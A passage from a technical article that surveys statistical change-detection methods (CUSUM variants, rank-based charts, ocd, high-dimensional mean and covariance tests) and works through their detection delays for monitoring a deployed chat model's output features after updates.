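If the operator knows the shape of the distribution, a better remedy is to use that distribution's likelihood ratio. *Generalized Analysis of a Distributed Energy Efficient Algorithm for Change Detection* (2009) points out that taking the log-likelihood ratio turns many heavy-tailed distributions into light-tailed ones. For the Pareto distribution, for example, a CUSUM on the raw values would have a much higher false-alarm probability than the likelihood-based CUSUM, with a similar delay. The t distribution benefits in the same way. If its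 scale rises by half, the log-likelihood ratio of a single observation cannot exceed 2.03, however extreme the value, so no outlier can raise an alarm alone. With the likelihood ratio, detecting a small change takes about 1.6 times as long as with normal data, instead of four times.

### How a fall in variance hides a shift

Changes in mean and variance can mask each other. Consider a chart of normally distributed values that raises an alarm whenever a value exceeds 3. If the mean rises from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation stays at 1, about one value in 44 exceeds the limit. If the standard deviation halves at the same time, only about one in 32,000 does, because the values cluster more tightly around the new mean.

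A variance test can miss the same kind of change. Suppose the mean rises by 0.6 and the variance falls from 1 to 0.64. The average squared deviation from the old mean is still 0.64 + 0.6² = 1, so the average increment of a CUSUM on squared deviations does not change. A CUSUM built to detect changes in both mean and variance would need about 57 requests to detect this one.

Masking can also affect charts that monitor mean and variance together. Parakulum and Li tested an adaptive chart by Yanhong Wu that detects shifts of the mean in either direction but only increases in variance. After a mean shift of 0.25, the chart took an average of 130.6 observations to raise an alarm when the standard deviation stayed at 1, 214.7 when it fell to 0.8, and 328 when it fell to 0.5. Detection slowed, even though less noise should make a shift easier to detect, because Wu's chart always assumes a new variance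 of at least 1.05 and so treats tightly clustered values as evidence against a change. At the chart's smallest settings for the mean and variance, the average gain in its statistic per observation falls from 0.031 to 0.013 when the standard deviation halves.

### An adaptive chart for unknown changes

A CUSUM built for the wrong change can fail even without masking, and in practice nobody knows the new mean and variance in advance. For example, a CUSUM built for a mean shift of 0.5 adds 0.5x − 0.125 at each request, so after a shift of 0.25 the average increment is zero.

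The most direct solution, the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR), tries every possible starting point for the change and, for each, finds the mean and variance that best fit the later data. It adapts to any change, but it has no simple recursion, so the work per request grows with the number of starting points. Lorden and the statistician Moshe Pollak proposed an adaptive CUSUM that avoids this search. It treats the last time the sum was zero as the probable change point and estimates the new distribution from the observations since then.

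Parakulum and Li extend this idea to mean and variance together. Each can rise, fall or stay the same, which gives nine combinations, or eight without the one in which nothing changes. Their chart runs one CUSUM for each of the eight. At every new observation, each CUSUM goes through these steps:

1. Take the observations since its last reset to zero, leaving out the newest one.
2. Estimate the new mean, the new variance or both, depending on the combination.
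3. Put these estimates into the normal formula for ℓ(x), evaluate it at the newest observation and add the result to the sum.
4. Reset the sum to zero if it has become negative.

The estimate leaves out the newest observation. Otherwise, it would partly fit that observation's random error, and the sum would tend to rise even without a change.

Estimates from one or two observations would vary widely, so Parakulum and Li pull them toward a starting value. For an increase in the mean, the estimate is (1 + S)/(4 + N), where N is the number of observations used and S is their sum. It starts at 0.25, reaches 0.64 after ten observations with an average of 0.8, and approaches the ordinary average as more data arrive. They don't let it fall below 0.25, the smallest shift they consider worth detecting.

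Parakulum and Li estimate the variance similarly, as (15 + Q/2)/(α − 1 + N/2), where Q is the sum of squared deviations and α is 12 for an increase and 16.3 for a decrease. They state starting values of about 1.15 and 1/1.15, but the printed formula gives 1.36 and 0.98, so this step is worth checking before implementing the chart. The stated values would follow from dividing by α + 1 instead of α − 1.

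The eight sums cannot share a threshold directly because, when nothing has changed, a value of 5 might be ordinary for one and rare for another. Parakulum and Li simulate unchanged data and, for each sum, calculate p, the share of its non-zero simulated values that are below the observed value. They then calculate q = −log(1 − p), which has the same distribution for all eight sums whenever the sum is above zero. The chart raises an alarm when the largest q exceeds a threshold found by simulation. The sum with the largest q also suggests what kind of change has occurred, such as a lower mean with a higher variance.

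Parakulum and Li compared their chart with three others, setting the ARL of each to 500. They ran 10,000 simulations for each kind of change, which always began after 50 observations. The GLR chart searches the latest 800 observations. The moving-average chart puts exponentially weighted averages of the data and of their squared deviations into a likelihood-ratio formula. Its parameter λ is the weight of the newest observation. The table shows the average delay for some of the changes:

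| New mean and standard deviation | Parakulum and Li | Wu | GLR | Moving average, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 1 | 101.3 | 130.6 | 101.3 | 99 |
| 1 and 1 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 12.3 |
| 0 and 1.2 | 83.4 | 121.3 | 78.1 | 90.3 |
| 0 and 2 | 9.3 | 14 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| 0 and 0.9 | 249.5 | not designed for this | 283.1 | 227.1 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 30.5 | not designed for this | 41.3 | 21.2 |
| 0.25 and 0.5 | 29.2 | 328 | 37.4 | 20.3 |

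The new chart avoids the masking that affects Wu's. It is also faster than the GLR chart when the variance falls, but slower when it rises. Detection takes longer when the change isn't known in advance. An ordinary CUSUM built for a mean shift of exactly 0.25 would need about 65 observations, by the approximation used above for thresholds, compared with 101.3 for the adaptive chart.

Parakulum and Li conclude that their chart offers the best overall balance, partly because the moving-average chart depends heavily on λ. For a standard deviation of 0.9, the moving-average chart's delay ranged from 162.7 observations with λ at 0.01 to 427.5 with λ at 0.2. But their results support simply setting λ to 0.05. With that setting, the moving-average chart was at most about 20% slower than theirs when only the mean or only the variance changed, and it was 30% faster when the standard deviation halved.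 It is also much simpler to program.

The comparison used an ARL of 500, and the ranking could differ at 300,000. The new chart would also be harder to set up at the longer ARL, because its threshold would depend on values of the eight sums that occur only a few times in a million observations. Estimating their frequency would take many millions of simulated values. The simulations also used normal data with a known mean and variance, so they do not test the chart on heavy-tailed data.

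### Charts based on ranks

Replacing each value with its rank removes the need to know the distribution. The largest of 100 values has rank 100 whether it lies 3 or 300 standard deviations from the mean, so outliers lose most of their influence.

The Lepage statistic uses ranks to test jointly for changes in average and spread. Ross (2021), in *Nonparametric Detection of Multiple Location-Scale Change Points via Wild Binary Segmentation*, builds it from two older statistics. The Mann–Whitney statistic adds up the ranks of the values before a possible change point, so it responds to a shift in the average. The Mood statistic adds up the squared distances of those ranks from the middle rank, so it responds to a change in spread. The Lepage statistic is the sum of the squares of these two statistics after each is standardized.

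For example, suppose the first four of eight values have ranks 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the last four have ranks 1, 2, 7 and 8. Both groups have an average rank of 4.5, so the Mann–Whitney part is 0. The squared distances of the first four ranks from 4.5 add up to 5. With no change, this sum would have an expected value of 21 and a standard deviation of 6.9. The Mood part is therefore (−16/6.9)², or about 5.3, and the whole Lepage statistic comes from the change in spread.

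Ross searches finished records with this statistic, but it also works on live data. *Parametric and Nonparametric Sequential Change Detection in R* (Ross, 2015) describes a software package that tests every possible change point after each new observation and compares the largest result with a threshold. The threshold varies over time to keep the chance of a false alarm at each step, given none so far, at a constant α, so the ARL is 1/α. The method needs no separate baseline, because it compares earlier and later parts of the same stream. It assumes independent values without ties, but many requests have the same value for features such as the number of sources an answer cites. Ross suggests giving tied values their average rank or breaking ties at random.

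Testing every possible change point takes a lot of computation. *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* (Li, 2017) avoids this by sorting values into categories that are equally common in the baseline. It runs one CUSUM with the categories ordered from low to high, which suits shifts in the average, and another with them ordered from the center outward, which suits changes in spread. Each CUSUM estimates the new category frequencies from the data since its last reset, and the chart uses the larger of the two sums.

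Categories can discard too much information about rare extreme values. With ten categories ordered from the center outward, the outermost contains the highest and lowest 5% of the baseline. If 5% of requests move by 4 standard deviations, as in the earlier example, the share in this category rises only from 10% to 14.5%. A CUSUM on that share alone would need about 1,280 requests to detect the change, compared with 119 for the variance CUSUM. Narrower outer categories would reduce this loss of information.

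Conover and colleagues keep more of the information by ranking each new value against all earlier ones and converting its rank into the corresponding point on a normal curve. If values are independent and nothing has changed, these scores are independent and almost normal, so the ordinary CUSUM formulas and thresholds apply approximately. The operator uses the squared scores to detect a change in spread.

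With 5,000 baseline requests, the highest possible score at the start of monitoring is 3.7, so a single outlier adds at most 3.4 to the variance CUSUM built for a standard deviation of 1.5, far below the threshold of 12.6. In the example with 5% of requests displaced, the cap lengthens the delay from 119 requests to about 220, or half an hour of traffic. For a feature with heavy tails, the longer delay is reasonable because the cap avoids several false alarms a day.

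## Combining many coordinates to detect a change in mean

The chat model's operator could run a separate mean CUSUM for each of the 64 features. If each had an ARL of 300,000 and the features were independent, together they would raise a false alarm about once every 4,700 requests, or twice a day. Raising every threshold by log 64, from 12.6 to 16.8, would bring the overall ARL back to 300,000. This correction also works for correlated features, and it lengthens each detection delay by only a third.

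A set of charts like this combines evidence by taking the largest of the 64 sums and ignoring the rest. If an update shifts many features slightly, all 64 sums may rise without any of them coming close to its threshold.

### The maximum and the sum of squares

The usual alternative is to add up squares. Take the latest n requests, let Sⱼ be the sum of feature j over them, and compute

Q = S₁²/n + S₂²/n + … + S₆₄²/n.

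We assume that the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1 before the change. Each term is then the square of a standard normal value, so Q has an average of 64 and a standard deviation of 11.3. After a shift, its average is 64 + n × (the sum of the squared shifts). We define the *size* of the change as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts.

A shift of 0.2 standard deviations in all 64 features has a size of 1.6, as does a shift of 1.6 in a single feature. For both, the sum of the squared shifts is 2.56. With no change, Q exceeds 128.5 with probability 1/300,000, so an average Q reaches that level after (128.5 − 64)/2.56, or about 25 requests. For the maximum, the delay is 16.8 divided by the KL divergence of one affected feature, which is half its squared shift. These first-order figures ignore the search over starting points for Q and assume that each CUSUM is built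 for the right shift:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Delay with the maximum | Delay with the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in all 64 features | 840 | 25 |
| 0.57 in eight features | 105 | 25 |
| 1.13 in two features | 26 | 25 |
| 1.6 in one feature | 13 | 25 |

The maximum is much slower than the sum of squares, Q, to detect a *dense* change, which affects most features slightly, but faster to detect a *sparse* change, which affects a few strongly. With 64 features, the maximum is faster only if a single feature accounts for most of the change. Having more features favors the maximum, because every unaffected feature adds noise to Q. With 3,584 independent features, Q would need about 154 requests to detect the shift of 1.6 in one feature, while the maximum would need only 16.

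An operator who knew the change in advance could detect it faster than either kind of pooling. The best possible delay is about 10 requests for all four shifts, according to the lower bound given in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026). In practice, nobody knows how many features a change will affect, so several methods combine the two kinds of pooling.

### The ocd procedure

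*High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection* (Chen, Wang and Samworth, 2020) describes a procedure called ocd, which combines many coordinates to detect a change in mean. It assumes independent, normally distributed observations with a known mean before the change and uncorrelated features of variance 1. The operator supplies β, the smallest size of change worth detecting.

The main difficulty with Q is choosing n, since the time of the change is unknown. In ocd, each feature's CUSUM supplies a guess, its last reset to zero, and ocd adds up the other features from that moment on. Because the size of the shift in any one feature is also unknown, ocd runs CUSUMs for a range of assumed shifts. For the chat model with β = 1.6, there are eight assumed shifts between 0.05 and 0.60, each upward and downward, which makes 16 CUSUMs per feature and 1,024 in total. At every new request,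 ocd goes through these steps:

1. For each CUSUM, add the new values of all 64 features to the totals kept since its last reset.
2. If the CUSUM has fallen to zero or below, reset it and its totals.
3. Take the largest of the 1,024 CUSUMs. This *diagonal* statistic detects changes concentrated in one feature.
4. For each CUSUM except those with the smallest assumed shift, square the totals of the other 63 features, divide by the number of requests since the reset, and add up the results. The largest of these sums is the *dense* statistic.
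5. Repeat step 4, but leave out features whose standardized total is below a cutoff. In practice the cutoff is √(2 log p), where p is the number of features, or 2.9 for the chat model. The largest result is the *sparse* statistic.
6. Raise an alarm if any of the three statistics reaches its own threshold.

The sum of squares in step 4 excludes the feature used to choose the starting point. When there is no change, each sum therefore has the same distribution as the sum of 63 squared standard normal values. Including the feature would add a total selected for being large, which would make the distribution hard to calculate.

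The work and memory per request are at most of order p² log p, however long the monitor has run. For the chat model, this means storing up to 65,536 totals, but usually fewer, because many CUSUMs were last reset at the same request and can share totals.

Chen and colleagues prove their guarantees for a slight variant of ocd that discards the oldest quarter to half of the data since each reset, so that requests from before the change don't contaminate the sums. The variant's ARL is at least the target when explicit formulas set the thresholds. For the chat model, these formulas give cautious thresholds of 22 for the diagonal statistic and 181 for the dense one. The same first-order approximation as before then gives about 28 requests for ocd to detect the shift of 1.6 in one feature and 47 to detect the shift of 0.2 in every feature.

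Simulation gives lower thresholds. One generates many streams with no change, each as long as the target ARL, and chooses the threshold that 63% of them exceed, because that is the usual chance of a false alarm within one ARL.

The delay guarantee shows how ocd adapts to the number of features that change. If β is close to the true size of the change, ϑ, the average delay is at most of the order of min(s, √p) × log²(p)/ϑ², where s is roughly the number of features that carry the change. This bound stops growing once s reaches √p, which is eight features for the chat model. A second bound, for the least favorable earlier data, keeps growing with s. The constants in both bounds are unknown, so neither bound can predict the delay in requests.

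Simulations with 100 features and an ARL of 5,000 agree with the contrast worked out above. The diagonal statistic alone took 40.6 observations to detect a change of size 1 in one feature, and the dense statistic took 74.4. When the same size of change was spread over all 100 features, the diagonal statistic took 169.9 and the dense statistic 75.2. The full procedure took 39.1 and 73.1, about as few as the better statistic in each case, and did not require specifying in advance which kind of change to expect.

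Chen and colleagues also compared ocd with three earlier methods. Mei's combines the features' CUSUMs by their sum or their maximum. The other two, by Xie and Siegmund and by Chan, search the latest 200 observations and assume that a certain fraction of the features has changed. The average delays were:

| Features affected, of 100 | Size of change | ocd | Mei | Xie and Siegmund | Chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
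| 5 | 1 | 46.9 | 125.9 | 47.3 | 42.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 74.4 | 268.3 | 89.6 | 102.1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 583.5 | 970.4 | 2,147 | 1,888.8 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1,005.8 | 1,912.9 | 3,598.3 | 3,406.6 |

The window methods do badly on small changes because a window of 200 observations contains too little evidence. A longer window would help but take more computation.

For the chat model, treating the baseline mean as known is likely to cause false alarms. An average over 5,000 baseline requests has a standard error of 0.014, and a CUSUM built for a shift of 0.053 climbs if the true mean differs from the recorded one by more than half that shift in the direction the CUSUM is meant to detect. This would happen by chance in about four of the 64 features. Their CUSUMs would climb steadily even if the stream hadn't changed, and would probably raise a false alarm within about a week. A baseline of 50,000 requests,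 or five days of traffic, would practically eliminate the problem.

### Monitors that allow for an estimated baseline

Three other methods treat the baseline as a sample with its own random error. The monitor in *Sequential change point detection in high dimensional time series* (Gösmann, Stoehr and colleagues, 2020) takes each feature and each possible change point, and compares the average since that point with the average of everything earlier, including the baseline. It multiplies the difference by the number of observations since that point, divides by the feature's baseline variability, and gives the result less weight as the record grows. It raises an alarm when the largest value over all features exceeds a threshold.

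This scheme limits the probability of any false alarm within a fixed monitoring period, instead of controlling the ARL. The data need not be normal, and observations may depend on recent ones. But the tails must not be too heavy, and it must be possible to order the features so that those far apart are nearly uncorrelated. Users can set the threshold with an asymptotic formula or by simulating normal data with the baseline's correlations.

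The simulations used the formula's threshold for a target false-alarm probability of 5% and a monitoring period as long as the baseline. With 500 baseline observations and 200 or 500 features, the false-alarm probability was between 2.8% and 6.1%. With 100 baseline observations and 200 features, it was between 7.3% and 13.7%, so the baseline should not be much smaller than the number of features. The chat model's 5,000 requests are ample by that standard.

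The greater drawback for the chat model is that the method detects late changes slowly. For a month of monitoring at 5%, the formula gives a threshold of 3.9. A shift of 1.6 in one feature would then take about 180 requests to detect at the start of the month, but about 5,200, or half a day, after two weeks. The weighting is better suited to monitoring periods only a few times longer than the baseline. *Change Point Detection and Localization in High-Dimensional Time Series* (Bastian, Tieplova and colleagues, 2026) shortens the delays by giving more weight to short, recent blocks of data, and its monitor can run without an end date.

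Both procedures in Li (2021), *Max-Type and Sum-Type Procedures for Online Change-Point Detection in the Mean*, pool the features by a sum of squares. "Max" and "sum" refer to how the procedures combine results over the candidate change points in a moving window, not over the features. The max-type procedure takes the largest result, as CUSUM does, while the sum-type procedure adds the results up, as Shiryaev–Roberts does.

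Li improves on the plain sum of squares. Expanding the square of a sum gives products of different requests and products of each request with itself. Li leaves out the second kind because they reflect only the variance, not a shift in the mean. The remaining terms average zero as long as the mean is constant. Dividing their sum by a standard deviation estimated from the baseline accounts for correlated features.

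The method assumes that requests are independent and normally distributed. It controls the ARL with thresholds calculated from formulas, without simulation, but the formulas are exact only in the limit of many features. With a target ARL of 7,000, the max-type procedure had a simulated ARL of 4,781 for 1,000 features and 6,867 for 2,500, while the sum-type procedure had 6,152 and 7,254. With only 64 features, an operator should check the threshold by simulation. The max-type procedure detected changes faster than the sum-type procedure, especially small changes.

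*Adaptive Change Point Monitoring for High-Dimensional Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds a statistic for sparse changes. The monitor estimates the sum of the sixth powers of the shifts as well as the sum of their squares. The squares add up to 2.56 for both of the chat model's example shifts, but the sixth powers add up to 0.004 for the dense shift and 16.8 for the sparse one. Summing a high power thus acts much like taking the maximum. The two statistics are nearly independent in large samples, so the monitor can run each at about half the permitted false-alarm probability and raise an alarm when either crosses its threshold.

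Like Gösmann's scheme, this one limits the false-alarm probability over a fixed period. It assumes that observations are independent over time, but they need not be normal. Wu and colleagues simulated 50 features, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbors, 100 baseline observations and 100 more for monitoring. After a change of size 1, the monitors detected it before the end of the period in these shares of runs, with the average delay in brackets:

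| Change | Squares | Sixth powers | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over all 50 features | 85% (47.9) | 27% (62.0) | 79% (50.7) |
| In one feature | 88% (51.2) | 99.7% (36.8) | 99.7% (39.2) |

In the same simulations, correlation between features changed the false-alarm probabilities of two methods that assume uncorrelated features. Wu and colleagues set thresholds for Mei's method and for one by Liu and others to give a false-alarm probability of 10% on independent features. When the correlation between neighboring features was raised to 0.8, the probability fell to 0% for Mei's method, which also stopped detecting changes, and rose to 40.9% for Liu's. The combined monitor's false-alarm probability stayed between 8% and 10%.

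Correlation matters as much for the simple statistic Q. If every pair of the chat model's features had a correlation of 0.3, the chance that Q exceeds 128.5 when nothing has changed would rise from 1 in 300,000 to about 1 in 25. Estimating the standard deviation from the baseline corrects most of this, but the theory behind Li's and Wu's thresholds also requires that no single direction account for most of the variation. The middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B violates that condition, since its effective number of directions was 1.02. An operator who monitors raw activations should therefore remove or rescale the dominant direction first.

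### Moen's grid of candidate change times

All these methods must limit the number of change points they consider. A moving window discards old evidence, and ocd uses individual features to choose the starting points. Moen gives a general way to turn many offline tests into online ones. After t requests, his method tests for a change at fewer than 3 log t past moments, which are spaced farther apart the older they are. After 300,000 requests, it tests 35 moments instead of 299,999.

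Moen's grid keeps each candidate in place until it drops it for good. The spacing alone would not save memory, because candidates at fixed distances from the present would move forward with each request, and the monitor would need old totals that it had not kept. After nine requests, for example, the monitor tests for a change after requests 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. After ten, it drops 6 and adds 9. It only has to store each feature's running total at the current candidates, because the difference between two totals is the sum over the requests between them.

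The true change point will often fall between candidates. But if the stream has run for no longer after the change than before it, there is a candidate whose recent side contains only post-change data, and at least half of it. At most a third of the older side then comes from after the change, so comparing the two sides' averages preserves at least two thirds of the difference in mean. A test that looks only at a narrow window around each candidate could miss the change. Rank statistics such as Lepage's don't suit the grid either, because they need every past value.

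Moen limits the false-alarm probability of each test run after t requests to at most δ/(3t² log t). These probabilities sum to less than δ over all candidates and all future requests, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is less than δ.

At each candidate change point, the test for a change in mean starts with the weighted difference between each feature's averages before and after, which Moen calls a CUSUM. It then tries several guesses at the number of affected features (1, 2, 4 and so on, and finally all of them). For each guess, it discards differences below a cutoff, squares the rest, subtracts from each square the value expected by chance and adds up the results. The cutoff is high for small guesses, which makes the test behave like a maximum, and large guesses have no cutoff, which gives a sum of squares.

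Moen's detector has a delay within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, however many features are affected. It does not require the mean before the change, but its guarantee assumes independent, normal features with a known, common variance. With p features and t requests so far, the computation per request grows as p log p × log t and the memory as p log t.

The choice between this detector and ocd may matter little in practice. Moen ran both on 100 features with the mean known, after setting thresholds for a 5% chance of a false alarm within 2,000 observations. Their delays were very similar, except that ocd was slightly slower when only one feature changed. The grid's main advantage is that it also works with tests for other kinds of change, including changes in covariance.

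### When only the spread changes

These monitors test for a change in the mean, but their thresholds depend on the variance. When only the spread changes, their behavior depends on how many features are affected and whether their spread increases or decreases.

These methods will probably miss an increase in the spread of one feature. In the earlier example with 5% of requests displaced, a mean CUSUM built for a shift of 0.5, with its threshold raised to 16.8 to allow for 64 features, would take about 19 days on average to raise an alarm. The average of the sum of squares, Q, would rise only from 64 to 64.8.

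If the spread of many features increases, the plain sum of squares raises an alarm that looks like a shift in the mean. A 20% rise in the variance of all 64 features makes Q exceed its threshold about once in 1,650 requests, so an alarm is likely within hours. New correlations between features have a similar effect even if no variance changes. The ocd procedure has the same weakness because it assumes uncorrelated features of variance 1.

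A change in spread is less likely to cause a false alarm with Li's and Wu's statistics, because they leave out the products that reflect the variance and so still average zero. But they fluctuate more when the spread grows, and the monitor still divides by the baseline standard deviation. If the variance of every feature doubles, the fluctuations double too, and a threshold of 4.6, which Li used on air-pollution data, works like one of 2.3. Gösmann's scheme also takes its variances from the baseline alone. This keeps a shift in the mean from distorting them, but larger fluctuations can again be mistaken for a shift.

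A fall in spread makes all these statistics smaller. A chat model whose answers became more uniform would not set off an alarm, and a real shift in the mean would take longer to detect. If every variance halved, Q would need about 38 requests instead of 25 to detect a change of size 1.6.

When one of these monitors raises an alarm, the operator should therefore compare the variances and correlations of recent requests with the baseline before concluding that an average has changed. A test designed to detect changes in both means and covariances would be better. *Simultaneous Detection and Localization of Mean and Covariance Changes in High Dimensions* (2025) provides one for data that has already been collected, using sums of squares for both types of change, and leaves a version for live streams to future work.

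## Detecting a change in variance or covariance across many coordinates

An update to the chat model can make all 64 of its features more variable, make only a few of them more variable, or change only the correlations between them. For example, long answers might stop citing more sources than short ones, even though answer lengths and citation counts vary as much as before. The sum of the 64 variances, called the total variance, rises if some or all features become more variable but stays the same if only the correlations change. A test that quickly detects one of these changes can be slow to detect another, or miss it.

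### Squared distance from the baseline mean

For each request, the simplest monitor subtracts the baseline mean from each of the 64 features, squares the differences and adds them up. It then runs an ordinary mean CUSUM on this squared distance. The statistic Q from the previous section adds up requests before squaring, which lets high and low values cancel. Squaring first prevents this, and the average squared distance equals the total variance.

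The delay depends on how many directions carry the variation. A cloud of Gaussian data has perpendicular axes along which it varies independently. The variances along these axes are the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ₆₄ of the covariance matrix, and their sum, the trace of the matrix, is the total variance. The squared distance is therefore λ₁z₁² + … + λ₆₄z₆₄², where the z's are independent standard normal values. Each z² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared distance has mean Σλ and variance 2Σλ². If every variance grows by a fraction ε, the mean rises by εΣλ. In standard deviations, this is a shift of

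εΣλ / √(2Σλ²) = ε√(r/2), where r = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

The quantity r is the *effective rank*. It equals 64 if all 64 eigenvalues are the same and 1 if a single direction carries all the variation. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.3, r is 9.6.

A mean shift of δ standard deviations has a KL divergence of about δ²/2. Here that is ε²r/4, so the delay is about 4 log(ARL)/(ε²r). For a 5% rise in every variance and an ARL of 300,000, this gives a delay of 315 requests at an effective rank of 64 and 2,520 at an effective rank of 8. When the effective rank is low, the 64 features are mostly redundant, so each request provides few independent measurements of the spread. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, where the effective rank was 1.02, the same rise would take about two days of traffic to detect.

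These figures assume Gaussian data. Heavier tails increase the standard deviation of the squared distance, so measuring that standard deviation on the baseline is safer than calculating it from the eigenvalues.

Squared distance is a poor test for a change in a few features. If the variance of one of 64 independent features doubles, the average squared distance rises only from 64 to 65, and detection takes about 3,230 requests. Running a separate variance CUSUM on each feature, with the threshold raised to 16.8, would take 109 requests.

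A shift in the mean also increases the squared distance. The shift of size 1.6 from the previous section adds 1.6² = 2.56 to its average, as much as a 4% rise in every variance would.

### Whitening and its estimation error

*Whitening* transforms the data so that the baseline features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The operator rotates each vector onto the principal axes of the baseline data and divides each coordinate by the baseline standard deviation along that axis. The effective rank is then 64, so a 5% rise in every variance takes about 315 requests to detect, however correlated the original features were.

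Whitening also makes the squared distance sensitive to some changes in correlation. Suppose the baseline features form 32 pairs, each with a correlation of 0.5, and an update removes these correlations. The ordinary squared distance still averages 64, but the whitened one rises to 85, a shift of almost two standard deviations. However, new correlations between features that were uncorrelated in the baseline leave the average at 64, because whitening only rescales those features.

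The operator has to estimate the covariance matrix before whitening, and the estimate gets worse as the number of coordinates p approaches the number of baseline vectors n. If all the true eigenvalues are 1, the estimated ones range from roughly (1 − √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))², by the Marchenko–Pastur theorem. With 4,096 coordinates and 5,000 baseline vectors, that is about 0.01 to 3.6. Whitening then divides the variance in some directions by about 0.01, which inflates it about a hundredfold. As a result, new requests from an unchanged model have an average whitened distance of about 22,700 instead of 4,096. The baseline vectors average exactly 4,096 because the estimate was fitted to them. A monitor that took its expected value from them would therefore raise a false alarm almost immediately.

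With 64 features, the estimated eigenvalues range from 0.79 to 1.24, but even this small error matters when the ARL is long. New requests have an average distance of 64.8 instead of 64. This bias causes a CUSUM built to detect a 5% rise to give a false alarm about every 40,000 requests, or four days. The operator can avoid the bias by estimating the covariance matrix from one half of the baseline and the expected distance from the other.

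For longer vectors, *shrinkage* reduces the error by pulling the estimated eigenvalues toward their average. Replacing each eigenvalue with the midpoint between it and the average would narrow the range from 0.01–3.6 to about 0.5–2.3, but it would also leave some of the original correlations in the whitened data.

### Comparing eigenvalues

To detect new correlations as well, a monitor can whiten a window of recent requests with the baseline covariance matrix and calculate the eigenvalues of the whitened data's covariance matrix. If nothing has changed, they are all 1 apart from random error. If two previously uncorrelated features acquire a correlation of 0.5, one eigenvalue rises to 1.5 and another falls to 0.5. Their average is still 1, so a test has to use the individual eigenvalues.

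Çadırcı and Singull (2026), in *Bootstrap-Calibrated Spectral Divergence Tests for Online Detection of Covariance Matrix Changes*, compare four measures of the difference between the old and new distributions. The first is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old, which for Gaussian data with a constant mean is ½Σ(λ − log λ − 1). The second swaps the two distributions, which replaces λ by 1/λ in this formula. The third is the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the Bhattacharyya distance. Both of these are symmetric in the two distributions.

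The thresholds account for estimation error in both the baseline and the window covariance matrices. To set each threshold, the method repeatedly simulates a new baseline and a new window from the estimated baseline distribution, recalculates both matrices, and records the divergence between them. The threshold is a high quantile of these divergences. To limit the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period, the method divides the permitted probability among all the windows in that period.

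In Çadırcı and Singull's test with 10 features, 500 baseline observations and windows of 50, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old was the best at detecting an increase in every variance, while the reversed divergence detected it poorly because of random error in the small eigenvalues. On unchanged data, some estimated eigenvalues are as low as 0.3, and their reciprocals make the reversed divergence large even without a change. Doubling every variance moves these eigenvalues closer to the baseline value of 1, which offsets much of the increase from the others. If we ignore error in the baseline, the reversed divergence rises only from about 0.8 to 1.1 on average, while the other direction rises from 0.6 to 2.1.

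The Jeffreys and Bhattacharyya measures were better at detecting changes that raised the variance in some directions and lowered it in others. All four measures had difficulty detecting changes in only one or two directions.

The chat model would need longer windows and many more simulations. A window of 50 requests is too short to estimate a usable covariance matrix for 64 features without shrinkage. With windows of 500 requests, there are 600 windows a month, so keeping the chance of a false alarm over the month to 5% means keeping it to one in 12,000 for each window. Çadırcı and Singull used 1,000 simulated samples per threshold, which is far too few to estimate such a rare event.

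### A test that needs no covariance estimate

Li and Li (2019), in *Online Change-Point Detection in High-Dimensional Covariance Structure with Application to Dynamic Networks*, avoid estimating and inverting the covariance matrix. They use the dot product of two requests, which multiplies matching features and adds up the results. If the requests are independent and have mean zero, the square of their dot product averages tr(ΣᵢΣⱼ), the trace of the product of their covariance matrices. The monitor keeps the latest H requests and goes through these steps:

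1. Split the window at a possible change point.
2. Average the squared dot products over all pairs before the split, and likewise over all pairs after it.
3. Add these two averages and subtract twice the average over pairs with one request on each side.
4. Combine the results for all possible splits in a weighted sum.
5. Divide the sum by its standard deviation, estimated from the baseline, and raise an alarm if the absolute value exceeds a threshold a.

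At the true change point, the expected result of step 3 is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the old and new covariance matrices. The square root of this sum is the *Frobenius norm* of the difference between the matrices. The norm includes every variance and covariance, so the test can detect all three kinds of change.

The method does not require Gaussian data, and it leaves out pairs of requests close enough in time to depend on each other. However, it does not apply when a few directions dominate the variation, as they do in many raw activations.

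A formula gives the ARL for each threshold, so the operator does not need simulations to choose one. For a window of 100 and a target ARL of about 5,000, the simulated ARLs ranged from 4,253 to 6,570, depending on the number of features and the dependence over time.

Some of Li and Li's simulations changed only the correlations. In one, 1,000 independent features became correlated, at 0.6 between neighbors and more weakly between features farther apart. With a window of 100, the test raised an alarm after 16.2 observations on average. When every pair of features instead took on a correlation of 0.6, the average was 2.8 observations.

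The window limits how small a change the test can detect, because it eventually contains only requests made after the change. Li and Li estimate that the Frobenius norm of the change must be at least √(a/H) times that of the original covariance matrix. To detect a 5% rise in every variance at an ARL of 300,000, the chat model's operator would need a window of about 1,600.

The table compares this test with simpler monitors for 64 features that are independent and have variance 1 before the change. Each CUSUM is designed for the actual size of the change, and the threshold for each set of CUSUMs is adjusted for the number in the set. The last column uses Li and Li's upper bound on the delay, and all figures are approximate.

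| Change | Squared distance | A variance CUSUM per feature | A correlation CUSUM per pair | Li and Li, window of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every variance rises by 5% | 315 | 27,700 | not detected | 1,600 |
| One variance doubles | 3,230 | 109 | not detected | 640 |
| One pair acquires a correlation of 0.5 | not detected | not detected | 145 | 900 |
| Every pair acquires a correlation of 0.3 | 700 | not detected | 440 | 35 |

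New correlations leave the mean of the squared distance unchanged but raise its standard deviation from 11.3 to 29.2. The CUSUM then crosses its threshold by chance, which explains the figure of 700. The engineer would probably mistake such an alarm for a rise in variance.

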